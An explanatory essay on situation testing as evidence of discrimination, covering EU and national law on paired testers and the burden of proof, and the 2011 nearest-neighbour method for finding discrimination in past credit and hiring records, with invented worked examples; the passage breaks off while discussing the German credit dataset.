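# Situation testing as a test of individual discrimination, and its nearest-neighbour approximations

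## What situation testing compares, and why group averages are not enough

Situation testing checks for discrimination by comparing how a decision-maker treats people who are alike in every relevant respect except membership of a protected group. A protected group is one that the law protects from discrimination in the case at hand, such as women or an ethnic minority; everyone else is in the unprotected group. In the original procedure, matched testers apply for the same job or flat. Since 2011, computer scientists have imitated this using records of past decisions, by finding the people most similar to someone who was refused.

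When situation testing is applied to past records, it starts from one person, the complainant. For example, an applicant in Finland asked for credit to pay for an online purchase, and the lender refused. According to Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring*, a case note from the European network of equality bodies, the lender based the refusal on a statistical score that used gender, age, language and place of residence, and nobody looked at the applicant's own finances. The national equality tribunal ruled that this was direct discrimination on several grounds at once and ordered a conditional fine of 100,000 euros.

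That applicant could see from the lender's formula what had gone into the decision. Most rejected applicants have only the refusal and a suspicion. They need to know whether the same lender would also have refused a similar person outside the group. Courts ask much the same question. Romei and Ruggieri (2013), in *A multidisciplinary survey on discrimination analysis*, cite a 1996 US judgment, *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, according to which an employment case depends on how the employer would have treated an employee of another race if everything else were the same.

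### Direct and indirect discrimination

European law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000) defines direct discrimination as treating someone worse, because of their racial or ethnic origin, than another person in a similar position is treated, was treated in the past or would be treated. Because the definition includes how another person "would be" treated, a complainant need not identify someone who was actually treated better, such as a rival applicant who got a loan. Indirect discrimination occurs where an apparently neutral rule would put people of one origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

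Romei and Ruggieri think that direct discrimination requires intent, and that the complainant has to prove it. According to *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023), the US doctrine of disparate treatment requires a discriminatory purpose, but direct discrimination in EU law does not. This second account looks right for the EU, because the directive's definition mentions no motive. The difference matters for any method that works from records, since a record of who got what can show a difference in treatment but very little about anyone's reasons.

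Whether a neutral rule is lawful depends on its purpose. Romei and Ruggieri note that a transport company may require its drivers to hold a truck-driving licence, even though fewer women than men have one. *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (Žliobaitė, 2015) contrasts this with a club that requires a driving licence as proof of identity and so may discriminate against people with impaired sight. Situation testing matches people on admissible attributes, which are the characteristics that a decision-maker may lawfully use. Holding a driving licence is an admissible attribute for the transport company but probably not for the club. Gender is not normally admissible in lending. FIN-FSA, the Finnish financial supervisor, told banks that they may use prohibited criteria in a credit decision only where the law supplies a justification.

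Somebody has to choose the admissible attributes before any comparison starts, and situation testing will not detect discrimination that comes from a bad rule on that list. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), another US case that Romei and Ruggieri describe, the employer required a high-school diploma for unskilled work, which in practice excluded most black applicants. An analyst who matched black and white applicants on the diploma would have found no difference in treatment, because the employer turned away everybody who lacked one. Situation testing is therefore mainly a test for direct discrimination.

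### The four-fold table

The traditional statistical evidence concerns groups. It starts from a table with two rows and two columns, which sorts everyone by group and outcome:

| | Refused | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected group | a | b | n₁ |
| Unprotected group | c | d | n₂ |

The refusal rates are p₁ = a/n₁ for the protected group and p₂ = c/n₂ for the unprotected group. An analyst can compare the groups using the difference in refusal rates, p₁ − p₂, the ratio of refusal rates, p₁/p₂, or the ratio of acceptance rates, (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂).

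Graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973 are the standard example. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) reports that the university admitted about 44.2% of 8,442 male applicants and 34.6% of 4,321 female applicants. The refusal rates are therefore p₁ = 0.654 for women and p₂ = 0.558 for men, a difference of 9.6 percentage points and a ratio of 1.17. The ratio of acceptance rates is 0.78, just below four-fifths. In US employment cases, a ratio below four-fifths counts as a prima facie case, meaning evidence strong enough that the accused party must show that it did not discriminate.

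Legal systems differ in which of these measures they emphasise. UK law mentions the difference, the EU Court of Justice has put more weight on the ratio of refusals, and US courts mostly use the ratio of acceptances. All three measures agree on whether the protected group did worse, but they can give very different answers about where it did worst. In *A Study of Top-K Measures for Discrimination Discovery*, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2012) searched 1,000 German credit records for subgroups in which protected people fared badly, and listed the 1,000 most extreme patterns by each measure. The list by ratio of acceptances left out a pattern in which the protected group's refusal rate was nearly eight times the other group's. For example, refusal rates of 8% and 1% differ by a factor of eight, but the corresponding acceptance rates, 92% and 99%, are nearly equal.

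### How a total can mislead

In an invented example, 100 women and 100 men apply to a company for jobs as drivers, and 20 of the women and 80 of the men hold a truck-driving licence. The company refuses everyone without a licence and a quarter of those with one. It therefore refuses 85 women (80 without a licence and 5 with one) and 40 men (20 without and 20 with). The women's refusal rate is 45 percentage points higher than the men's and more than double it. This large gap disappears when we compare women and men with the same qualification, because the company refuses 25% of licence-holders of each sex and everyone without a licence.

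Statisticians call this kind of reversal or disappearance Simpson's paradox, and Berkeley is a real example. Admission rates for men and women did not differ significantly within individual departments, but women had applied more often to the departments that were hard to get into. Romei and Ruggieri describe breaking down the figures in this way as a well-known defence against allegations of discrimination, and accept it for Berkeley because the departments' boards made the decisions.

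The defence is weaker than it looks. Bhadane and colleagues recall that the statistician William Kruskal objected to the original analysis because some unrecorded factor may influence both which department people choose and whether they get in. If the women who applied to a department were better prepared than the men, for instance, equal admission rates there would conceal unequal treatment. Even a sound comparison of similar applicants could clear only the admissions boards, not the influences on which departments people chose. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) notes the original Berkeley study's own conclusion that women's socialisation and education had steered them towards crowded and poorly funded fields.

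Totals can also err in the other direction and hide discrimination that is there. Suppose a bank has two branches, and that within each branch the women and men who apply are equally creditworthy:

| | Women applying | Women refused | Men applying | Men refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North branch | 40 | 24 (60%) | 80 | 32 (40%) |
| South branch | 60 | 12 (20%) | 20 | 4 (20%) |
| Whole bank | 100 | 36 (36%) | 100 | 36 (36%) |

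The manager at North refuses women 1.5 times as often as men, while the manager at South treats both sexes equally. Yet the bank as a whole refuses exactly 36% of each sex, because most of the women applied to South, where refusals are rare. An auditor who looked only at the bottom row would find no difference, and the bank's overall figures would not help a woman whom North had turned down.

Pedreschi and colleagues raise the same concern with a hypothetical lender whose overall record shows no discrimination but who hardly ever gives older women car loans. Averaging the gaps from each branch can also hide discrimination. Bhadane and colleagues note that if one department favours men and another favours women, the two biases can cancel in a weighted average.

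Splitting the data until every cell holds only comparable people works for one or two attributes. But five attributes with four values each already give 1,024 cells, and most of them will hold too few people for a comparison. This is a large part of the practical case for starting from the complainant and searching for similar people.

### Group criteria and individual criteria

The measures in the four-fold table serve as group criteria, which set conditions on averages. The best known is statistical parity, which requires each group to get the good outcome at the same rate. An individual criterion instead sets a condition on how a decision-maker treats particular people relative to others like them.

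In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) argued that parity alone is not enough. In one example, a firm deliberately picks unqualified members of the protected group so that it can later use their failure to justify excluding the group. The rates are equal, but the qualified members whom the firm passed over have good reason to complain. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives an example of a small hiring sample in which the rate is 0.33 for both men and women, although similar applicants get different results.

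Dwork and colleagues proposed a precise alternative. Let d(x, y) be the distance between two people with respect to the task, near zero if they are alike, and let M(x) be the probabilities that a decision procedure assigns to the possible outcomes for person x. The procedure is fair if, for every pair of people,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. With a yes-or-no decision and the simplest choice of D, two applicants at distance 0.1 may differ in their chance of acceptance by at most ten percentage points. Everything then hangs on d. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it, and they concede that justifying access to such a measure is among the hardest parts of their scheme.

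Situation testing is also an individual criterion, but a narrower one. The inequality above protects any two similar people, including two women, from arbitrary differences in treatment. Situation testing covers only differences that follow group membership, because a lender who treats two similar women differently may be careless or capricious without discriminating by sex. Žliobaitė illustrates this with a "twin test", in which twins who share every characteristic except gender should get the same prediction. Žliobaitė's survey places situation testing among the measures used to identify each person who has suffered discrimination and then count them. Most of the other measures in the survey give the size of an average gap.

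This contrast can be overstated. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that individual and group criteria can express the same moral concerns, and that they seem to conflict mostly when people apply them without stating their assumptions about where the unfairness comes from. Binns also observes that a supposedly individual measure still generalises across people who share the same recorded features, which makes it a special case of a group measure. This seems correct, and it applies to situation testing on records, which compares refusal rates between small groups of people with similar records and cannot account for the complainant's unrecorded qualities.

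### Finding the similar people

Most versions of the method find those people with a search borrowed from k-nearest-neighbour classification, one of the simplest techniques in machine learning. A program compares a new record with every stored past record, using a distance function (a formula that gives two records a smaller number the more alike they are). It picks the k closest records and predicts the outcome that most of them had. If k is 5 and three of the five neighbours were refused, it predicts a refusal. The attributes must first be put on a common scale, or differences in income in euros would outweigh differences in years of experience. One way to do this is to divide each difference by the largest difference in the data for that attribute. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) presents a much later version of the method and still uses this search because it is intuitive and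 easy to implement.

Situation testing looks at how many of the complainant's nearest neighbours were refused and which group they belong to. It doesn't need the prediction itself, since the complainant already has an outcome. Ignoring group membership can hide a wide gap between groups, as Žliobaitė shows with the consistency measure, which compares each person's outcome with those of the nearest neighbours from any group. Suppose a lender's records contain only an address, all the non-white applicants live in one neighbourhood and all the white applicants in another, and the lender refuses everyone in the first and accepts everyone in the second. Each person's outcome matches those of their nearest neighbours, so consistency is perfect even though the gap between the groups is as wide as it can be. The 2011 method avoids this problem by searching inside and outside the protected group separately.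 In this example, though, the nearest white applicants all live in the other neighbourhood, and whether they are fair comparators depends on whether the lender may lawfully consider an address.

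## Paired testers as evidence in court

In the original form of situation testing, the organisers send two people with matching profiles to ask for the same flat or job and compare the answers, so they don't have to search for comparable people. *Situācijas testēšanas izmantošana diskriminācijas pierādīšanai* (2014), a comparative study by the Latvian Centre for Human Rights, reports that the British research institute Political and Economic Planning ran the first European tests in 1967. According to the study, the institute found much more discrimination than people had assumed, and its results helped to improve British law.

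In the United States, fair-housing organisations developed the method in the 1970s to check individual complaints. When a black or Latino applicant reported that a landlord had turned them away, the organisation sent a white person to ask about the same home. If the landlord now offered it, the organisation had strong evidence of discrimination. Testing later expanded with government money. A federal programme for fair-housing work, much of it testing, grew from $3 million in 1990 to $26 million in 1995, and the number of housing tests rose from 7,000 in 1990 to 20,000 in 1996. The Department of Justice started its own testing programme in 1991, usually with audio recorders. From 1992 on, the department filed 98 court complaints based on tests, according to Latvijas Cilvēktiesību centrs. Testing for discrimination in hiring began in 1989. Tests can also check whether a company keeps its promises.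 When a restaurant chain settled a case about discrimination against black customers for $45 million in 1994, independent monitors gained the right to run several hundred tests a year.

The EU equality directives of 2000 do not mention situation testing. But as countries in eastern Europe wrote the directives into national law, organisations in Hungary, Czechia and Slovakia took up the method, mainly to test how businesses treated Roma. They wanted evidence for individual complaints, whereas the British researchers of 1967 wanted to measure how common discrimination was, which takes a careful sample and a great many tests. Marc Bendick, one of the method's American pioneers, wrote that "testing generates studies that are also stories". A complainant's lawyer may need only a few tests, with a full account of what everybody said, to establish what one landlord did.

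### Running a test

Suppose several Roma callers complain to an equality body (a public institution that assists victims of discrimination) that a letting agency told them its flats were already taken. A coordinator plans a test and recruits two testers, one Roma and one not, but will not visit the agency.

Both testers get the same profile of admissible attributes: similar steady jobs, equal salaries, equally good references and the same move-in date. They should also be close in age, dress and manner, because an agent may react to those too. The profile has to be good enough for the flat, because if an agent would refuse both testers for lack of income, the test reveals nothing about the treatment of Roma. Latvijas Cilvēktiesību centrs reports that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law on job discrimination, similarly advises that in job tests the testers'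 qualifications must match what the job requires.

The testers then rehearse until they ask the same questions and have the same answers ready. They do not argue with a refusal or invite remarks about Roma, because the agency could later blame a difference in treatment on their behaviour.

In a housing test, it makes sense for the Roma tester to ask first. If the agent tells this tester that the flat has gone and offers it to the other tester an hour later, the agent cannot claim that somebody took it between the visits, as they could if the order were reversed. A fixed order can bias other tests. A nightclub fills up during the evening, so whoever arrives second may have a worse chance of getting in. In a long series of visits, the coordinator can vary the order and check whether it made a difference.

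After each visit, the testers separately fill in a questionnaire with the time, the employee's name and the exact words of any refusal. An audio recording is better evidence of the words, where national law permits one. The coordinator should also decide before the visits which differences will count, because somebody who starts looking for them afterwards will probably find one. For example, an agent might show the flat to both testers but ask only one for bank statements.

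One pair of visits can go wrong by accident, so the testers repeat them. Ringelheim (2019), in *The Burden of Proof in Anti-discrimination Proceedings*, a study that concentrates on Belgium, France and Ireland, describes tests with dozens or hundreds of repetitions. Here are invented results for 40 pairs of visits to the letting agency:

| What the agency did | Pairs of visits |
|---|---|
| Offered the flat to both testers | 18 |
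| Refused both testers | 8 |
| Offered it only to the non-Roma tester | 11 |
| Offered it only to the Roma tester | 3 |

The agency refused the Roma tester 19 times out of 40 and the other tester 11 times, a difference of 20 percentage points. This difference comes entirely from the 14 pairs in which the agency refused only one tester. If the agency ignored ethnic origin and the testers were alike in everything else, each of those 14 pairs would be as likely to favour one tester as the other. The chance that 11 or more would favour the non-Roma tester, as happened here, is then 470 in 16,384, or about 3%.

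Small tests are much weaker by this standard. If the testers make only three pairs of visits and all three favour the non-Roma tester, chance alone would produce that result one time in eight.

### Shifting the burden of proof

Courts do not apply a fixed statistical standard, which helps complainants. But in an ordinary civil case, whoever makes an allegation has to prove it, and in discrimination cases this often defeated people with good claims. In Equinet's *Proving Discrimination* (2003), the record of an experts' meeting, an official of the Belgian equality body recalls a 1997 study that found statistically significant ethnic discrimination in the Belgian labour market. Yet no case of that kind had ever reached court under the country's anti-racism law. The Belgian lawyer Patrick Humblet writes in the same volume that part of the difficulty is that an employer can say a woman missed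 promotion because she was more negligent or less polite than her male colleague, and a judge can hardly check whether that is true.

The EU Court of Justice eased the rule in two cases about women's pay, *Danfoss* (1989) and *Enderby* (1993), and the directives of 2000 extended the change to other grounds of discrimination. The complainant must make out a prima facie case by establishing "facts from which it may be presumed" that discrimination took place. The respondent then has to prove that it did not discriminate.

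For direct discrimination, as Ringelheim explains, complainants must show that the respondent treated them unfavourably and that the protected characteristic was probably the reason. A rejection letter usually proves the unfavourable treatment. Complainants mostly struggle to prove the reason, and countries differ in how much evidence they require. Belgium's Constitutional Court and the Irish courts require more than a refusal and membership of a protected group. Chopin and Germaine (2026), in *A comparative analysis of non-discrimination law in Europe 2025*, describe an easier rule in Czechia, where complainants must prove that somebody put them at a disadvantage or treated them unusually, but need only allege that a protected ground was the reason.

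A paired test can provide evidence of why an applicant was refused. If a letting agency tells a Roma caller that a flat has gone and then offers it to a non-Roma caller with the same income and references, a judge can reasonably infer that ethnic origin made the difference, although the agency still has a chance to reply. The inference need not be the only one, or even the most likely. The Irish Labour Court has held that discrimination only has to be within the range of conclusions that one could reasonably draw from the proven facts. Three pairs of visits may therefore be enough in court even though they are weak statistical evidence, particularly if a genuine applicant has had the same experience.

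Ringelheim distinguishes two ways of using a test. An applicant who was refused a flat and took no part in the test can cite it to support other evidence. The court must then accept that the agency treated the applicant as it later treated the testers, perhaps over a different flat. Alternatively, a tester can sue over a refusal during the test. The evidence then concerns the exact refusal at issue, but the tester never wanted the flat.

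To rebut the presumption, the agency could show that the testers gave different answers about their income, or that the flat came back on the market between the visits. Justifying a difference made on ethnic grounds would be much harder, because the directives allow very few justifications for direct discrimination. Good intentions would not help either, since motive does not matter. LawEuro's *6.2. Circumstances irrelevant for the finding of discrimination* (2019), which reproduces part of the official handbook on European non-discrimination law, gives the example of *Feryn* (2008), where a Belgian employer blamed a discriminatory hiring policy on customers' preferences and the EU Court did not treat this as relevant.

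National judges do not always require respondents to meet their part of the burden of proof. Chopin and Germaine criticise a 2023 decision in which Sweden's Labour Court let an employer rely on its own risk analysis without objective evidence that the risks existed.

### Where courts admit the tests

EU law lets each country decide what counts as evidence. According to Ringelheim, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, France, Denmark, Finland and Sweden had accepted situation tests by 2019. Irish legislation did not mention them, and nobody had used one in an Irish discrimination case.

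France's highest ordinary court, the Court of Cassation, accepted tests in criminal proceedings in 2005. The next year, Parliament added a rule to the Penal Code that discrimination is still an offence if the victim asked for the service in order to expose it. French judges are strict about the reliability of tests, however, and generally want other evidence too. Some of this strictness is justified, because the shared burden of proof does not apply in criminal cases, so a prosecutor has to use the test to prove discrimination outright.

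A Belgian law of 2003 listed situation tests among the facts that could raise a presumption of discrimination, but it required a royal decree to regulate them, and no government ever issued one. The law that replaced it in 2007 does not use the term, and refers instead to signs that people who share a protected characteristic repeatedly fare badly, and to signs that the complainant was comparable to someone outside the group who fared better. Ringelheim argues that a conclusive test combines both and should therefore still be admissible, which seems right.

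The Brussels region removed the doubt for employment cases in 2017, but with conditions. Designated officials, victims, and organisations supporting a victim may run tests. They may not pick employers at random, and the test must not amount to provocation. Officials and organisations also need a prior complaint or report, and strong signs of discrimination at the employer or in its sector. A 2018 federal law also lets labour inspectors test employers, but it does not settle whether courts may use the results.

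These conditions protect employers from speculative tests, but they can also leave discrimination untested. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), between 5% and 11% of victims report discrimination, depending on the survey. If rejected applicants suspect nothing or see no point in complaining, officials may never have grounds to test the employer. The Brussels rule is less restrictive than it could be because the warning signs may concern a whole sector.

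A test whose main evidence is a secret recording may succeed or fail depending on the court. *Evidence in discrimination cases and the place of situation testing* (Do, 2013), a set of training slides for equality bodies, calls recordings highly effective but warns of uncertainty about admissibility and privacy. Courts in Ireland and Belgium have accepted secret recordings in some discrimination cases. In 2013, the social chamber of the French Court of Cassation, which hears employment disputes, excluded a secretly recorded private telephone call. In 2019, the Toulouse Court of Appeal admitted a secret recording in a harassment case because the complainant needed it as proof and the intrusion on the other party's privacy was proportionate.

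### Testers who did not want the flat or the job

The best-known American ruling arose after Havens Realty Corporation falsely told Paul Coles, a black man who wanted to rent a flat in a complex in Richmond, Virginia, that none was available. Coles complained to HOME, a fair-housing organisation, which sent a black tester, Coleman, and a white tester, Willis, to ask about several of the company's flats. Each time, the company told Coleman that nothing was available and later told Willis that there was a vacancy.

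In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the US Supreme Court held unanimously that Coleman could sue, as Latvijas Cilvēktiesību centrs recounts. The Fair Housing Act forbids landlords to lie about vacancies because of someone's race, so the company's lie injured Coleman even though Coleman had no wish to rent and expected to be lied to. The court also let HOME claim its own damages. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission takes the view that people who test employers may sue as well, even if they would never have accepted the job.

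A group of Swedish law students tested whether nightclubs and restaurants turned people away because of their ethnic origin. In 2008, Sweden's Supreme Court held that the students could bring claims even though they had gone there to collect evidence. But it allowed lower damages because they had not actually wanted the evening out they were denied. On this reasoning, a tester suffers the insult of unequal treatment like anyone else, but not the loss of the service.

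The compromise seems fair to both sides, but it makes testing financially unattractive, because a tester risks the same legal costs as other complainants for a smaller award. Chopin and Germaine report that people who lose discrimination cases in Sweden sometimes have to pay the winner more than €20,000 in costs. Most complainants avoid this risk by bringing small claims, which restricts the remedies they can get.

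The EU Court of Justice was less receptive in *Kratzer v. R+V Allgemeine Versicherung* (2016). Nils-Johannes Kratzer, a lawyer, had applied for a job with an insurance company solely to bring a discrimination complaint. The court ruled that someone in that position is not seeking "access to employment" and so cannot rely on the directives that protect job applicants. It added that such an application could be an abuse of rights. The handbook that LawEuro reproduces contrasts this with the Swedish ruling and suggests that the EU Court approaches situation testing differently.

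The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. *Kratzer* concerned employment and the directives on discrimination at work on grounds such as sex and age, whereas the Swedish students wanted to enter restaurants, and a separate directive covers ethnic discrimination in services. *Kratzer* also doesn't affect applicants who really wanted a job and cite a test that other people carried out. But it makes suing in their own name risky for job testers, unless national law protects them more generously than the directives require.

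An equality body may be able to avoid the problem by suing in its own name. The Belgian body did so in *Feryn*, after the firm's owner announced that he would not hire people of Moroccan origin, and the EU Court did not require an identifiable victim. Under two further directives, which member states had to apply by June 2026, every equality body must be able to do at least one of the following: sue on behalf of victims, join a case in their support, or sue in its own name in the public interest. Where a country chooses the last option, the tester can appear as a witness and need not claim to have wanted the job. None of the rulings above settles whether a test alone would then be enough, since Feryn's owner had stated his policy publicly.

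### How alike two testers can be

A test depends on the testers being alike apart from the protected characteristic, but no two people are exactly alike in every other way. One may be friendlier, or quicker to answer an awkward question. Repeating the test does not remove these differences if the same two people make every visit. If the Roma tester in the example were the less confident speaker, this would bias all 40 pairs of visits in the same direction. The arithmetic behind the 3% figure would still be correct, but the result would show only that the agency preferred one tester to the other.

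The coordinator can reduce the problem by using several pairs of testers. An agency that refused six Roma testers and accepted their six partners would have to argue that every Roma tester made a worse request for a flat than their partner did. The coordinator can also send two non-Roma testers with the same profile to see how often the agency gives different answers for no apparent reason. Some differences between testers will remain, but a prima facie case does not require testers to be identical.

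Testers' expectations are harder to control. A tester who expects a refusal may sound hesitant or take a curt answer as final. Written reports and recordings guard against misreporting, and keeping the partner's result secret stops testers from adjusting their accounts to match it. But a Roma tester can usually guess what the test is about, and a recording will not show whether the tester's hesitation on the telephone affected the agent's answer.

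Correspondence tests avoid this difficulty by using written applications instead of live testers, so a tester's manner or hesitation can't affect the result. A researcher sends an employer two applications with equivalent qualifications, under names that suggest different ethnic origins, and counts the invitations to interview. The applications have to differ a little in wording, or the employer would notice. The researcher therefore assigns the names at random, so that any advantage of one text over the other averages out over many employers. One person can send hundreds of applications cheaply.

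This is a large improvement for research, but it is less useful to a complainant. A name may suggest social class or age as well as ethnic origin, so an employer can dispute what the name conveyed. An invented applicant also cannot sue. A small firm that hires one person a year offers only one opportunity for a comparison, however cheap the letters are. Live testers face the same shortage of opportunities, and each visit takes up the time of two people and the coordinator.

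Businesses object that testers provoke the discrimination they report. This objection seems weak where the tester makes the same request as any other customer, because the agent can still give both the same answer. It is stronger against a tester who presses a reluctant agent to explain a refusal, or who keeps asking until someone says something offensive. Businesses also complain that testers waste their time. This is a stronger objection, especially in recruitment, where a false candidate may take an interview slot from a real one. Testers can limit the harm by withdrawing as soon as they have an answer.

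More seriously, tests can cover only the early stages of a decision. Testers can find out whether an agency will show them a flat, but they have to stop before signing the lease, so they may miss a landlord who demands a larger deposit from Roma tenants. Promotion, pay and dismissal are almost impossible to test, because a tester would first have to work for the employer, perhaps for years. Loans are also difficult to test. A tester can ask a bank about its terms, but the decision may depend on verified income and repayment history, which the organisers cannot honestly invent. For decisions like these, the comparison has to use people whom the employer or lender has already accepted or refused.

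## The 2011 method: two sets of neighbours for each rejected person

In a live test, the organisers make two people alike and then wait for somebody to decide about them. Luong, Ruggieri and Turini (2011), in *k-NN as an implementation of situation testing for discrimination discovery and prevention*, instead started from decisions that a lender or employer had already made and searched the records for similar people, so that past applicants could stand in for testers. (Some later papers, including *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, cite the first author, Binh Thanh Luong, as Thanh.) The analyst can then examine decisions that testers cannot reach, but has to compare the complainant with people who are only similar, and can judge that similarity only from the information in the records.

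### Earlier searches for discriminatory rules

From 2008, Ruggieri, Turini and their colleague Dino Pedreschi searched decision records for rules of the form "if an applicant belongs to group A and is in situation B, the lender refuses". *Discrimination Discovery*, a set of lecture slides from the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, explains the calculation. A program finds the refusal rate for members of the group in that situation and divides it by the refusal rate for everyone in the same situation. If a lender refuses 75% of black applicants in New York City and 25% of all applicants there, the ratio is 3. The analyst decides in advance which ratio counts as discriminatory.

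The slides apply a limit of 3 to a German credit file. Among people with no known savings, 18% had the bad outcome, compared with 27% of the women among them who were married, separated or divorced. The ratio is about 1.5, which is below the limit, so the rule does not count as discriminatory. Among people borrowing for a used car, 17% had the bad outcome, compared with 100% of the women among them who were in the same marital status group and aged about 53 or more. That ratio is about 6, so the rule counts as discriminatory.

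MPI-SWS lists several weaknesses of this approach. A defendant can object that the group in a rule mixes people with very different skills. The search also produces many rules about small groups, with no overall account of who suffered discrimination. It works only with categories, so an analyst has to divide ages, incomes and interest rates into bands before starting. One could add that a rate of 100% may come from a handful of people.

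The program starts from the complainant and compares each rejected person only with similar people. This deals with the first objection, at least for the skills that appear in the records.

### Measuring how alike two applicants are

The program splits the records into the protected group and everyone else. To measure the distance between records, Luong and colleagues use only the admissible attributes. Matching on an inadmissible attribute, such as the diploma in *Griggs*, would hide discrimination, and leaving out an admissible one, such as the truck-driving licence in the drivers example, would make a justified difference look like discrimination.

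The function handles each kind of attribute differently:

- For a number, such as income, the program converts each value x to a z-score, z = (x − m)/s, where m is the average of that attribute and s its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread. It then takes the difference between the two z-scores. The average cancels out, leaving |x − y|/s.
- For a category, such as the purpose of a loan, the distance is 0 if the two people match and 1 if they do not.
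- For categories with an order, such as savings bands, the program replaces each band by its rank and puts the ranks on a common scale, for example from 0 for the lowest band to 1 for the highest. The distance is the difference between the scaled ranks.

The total distance is the average over all n attributes:

d(x, y) = [d₁(x₁, y₁) + d₂(x₂, y₂) + … + dₙ(xₙ, yₙ)] / n.

Here is an invented case. A bank has refused a woman a loan, and the program measures how far two male applicants are from her:

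| Attribute | Complainant | Man B | Distance | Man C | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income (s = €800) | €2,400 | €2,800 | 0.50 | €2,400 | 0 |
| Years in current job (s = 5) | 3 | 5 | 0.40 | 3 | 0 |
| Purpose of the loan | Car | Car | 0 | Furniture | 1 |
| Savings band, out of five | Second | Third | 0.25 | Second | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.29 | | 0.25 |

The program treats Man C as the better match, although he wanted the money for something else. A loan officer might well disagree. The formula makes a different purpose count as much as a difference of €800 a month in income, only because €800 is the standard deviation. It also makes every mismatch between categories equally large, so a new car is as far from a used car as it is from a university course. A few very rich applicants would raise the standard deviation, which would make ordinary differences in income count for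 less.

Equal weights are easier to defend in a dispute because nobody can accuse the analyst of adjusting them to get a result. But they are still a choice, and no bank is likely to give every attribute the same importance. *From Laws to Algorithms Detecting Unfairness in Machine Learning Models* (2024) notes that Lenders and Calders later built on this function by learning the weights from data.

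### Counting refusals on each side

The program next computes the distance from the complainant to every other woman in the records and keeps the k nearest. It does the same for the men. With k = 8, the search might produce these neighbours, among whom Man C is the fifth man and Man B the sixth:

| Neighbour | Distance of woman | Bank's decision | Distance of man | Bank's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
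| 1 | 0.06 | Refused | 0.08 | Approved |
| 2 | 0.09 | Refused | 0.12 | Approved |
| 3 | 0.13 | Approved | 0.17 | Approved |
| 4 | 0.15 | Refused | 0.21 | Refused |
| 5 | 0.18 | Refused | 0.25 | Refused |
| 6 | 0.22 | Refused | 0.29 | Approved |
| 7 | 0.24 | Refused | 0.31 | Refused |
| 8 | 0.27 | Approved | 0.34 | Approved |

The bank refused six of the eight women and three of the eight men. The method's central quantity, diff, is the share of protected neighbours whom the bank refused minus the share of unprotected neighbours whom it refused:

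diff = 6/8 − 3/8 = 0.375.

The program flags the complainant as discriminated against if the bank refused her and diff is at least t, a threshold the analyst sets. It flags her if t is 0.10 but not if t is 0.40. The result therefore depends on k and t, and with only sixteen neighbours, a gap of this size could easily arise by chance.

The complainant must not count as her own neighbour. Her record is at distance zero from itself, so it would always rank first, and it always contains a refusal. In this example it would replace the eighth woman, who got her loan, and raise diff from 0.375 to 0.5.

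Distance determines only who gets into the table. The eighth neighbour counts as much as the first, even though the eighth man here is four times as far from the complainant as the first.

The complainant's own refusal makes her eligible for a flag but does not enter into diff, which measures only how the bank treated her neighbours. If the bank had approved all sixteen neighbours, diff would be zero and the program would not flag her, even though everyone who resembled her got a loan. Her refusal might have resulted from a clerk's mistake or from a manager's prejudice against her in particular, but diff would be zero either way.

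The 2011 method requires a pattern among people like the complainant, whereas in a live test one refusal followed by an offer to a matched tester counts as evidence. The method is therefore poorly suited to detecting a single act of prejudice by somebody who usually doesn't discriminate.

The procedure also works for decisions that are amounts, such as wages and interest rates, if the analyst compares averages instead of shares. If a bank charges the eight nearest women 7.1% on average and the eight nearest men 6.4%, the difference is 0.7 percentage points, and t must also be in percentage points. For wages, the analyst subtracts the women's average from the men's, because a lower wage is the worse outcome. With so few neighbours, one person can change an average considerably. If one of the eight men earns €8,000 more than the others, he raises the men's average by €1,000.

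### What the flagged people have in common

After testing every rejected member of the protected group, the analyst has a list of flagged people but doesn't know what they have in common. To find out, Luong and colleagues label each protected person's record by whether the program flagged that person, then train a classifier to predict the label from the other attributes. They use classifiers that people can read, including a decision tree, which sorts people through a series of questions, and one that produces a short list of if-then rules. An equality body could use the resulting description of flagged people to decide which applications to investigate, or to write profiles for live testers.

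They tried this on the German credit file, the same 1,000 records that Pedreschi and colleagues searched for extreme patterns. Each record has 20 attributes and a good or bad rating, and the researchers treated a bad rating as a refusal. The protected group was non-single women, k was 32 and t was 0.10. With 32 neighbours on each side, diff is always a multiple of 1/32, so the program flagged a badly rated woman if her protected neighbours had at least four more bad ratings than her unprotected neighbours.

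The decision tree they printed implies that the program flagged 65 of the 109 badly rated women, or about 60%. Žliobaitė calculates the count of discriminated people the same way, dividing the number flagged by the number of rejected people in the protected group. The MPI-SWS slides describe the result as 60% of non-single women, which is misleading because the 109 are only the women with bad ratings, and the program cannot flag anyone with a good one.

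According to the tree, the flagged women had no dependants and wanted small loans. The rule list also picked out small loans, combined with either many instalments or a short time at the current address. When the researchers defined the protected group by age, young borrowers had larger values of diff than middle-aged and older ones.

Luong and colleagues report a precision of 0.847 and a recall of 0.769. With 65 flagged women, these figures correspond to a description that fits 59 women, 50 of whom were flagged, and misses the other 15 flagged women. Recall is the share of flagged women whom the description covers, so it does not mean that 77% of non-single women suffered discrimination. Both figures measure only how well the description reproduces the flags, not whether the flags were right.

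#### What the German ratings record

The larger problem is that the German file contains no refusals. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), who examined the files that researchers in this field use most in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, report that the bank had granted a loan to all 1,000 people in it. The rating records whether each borrower later paid every instalment on time.

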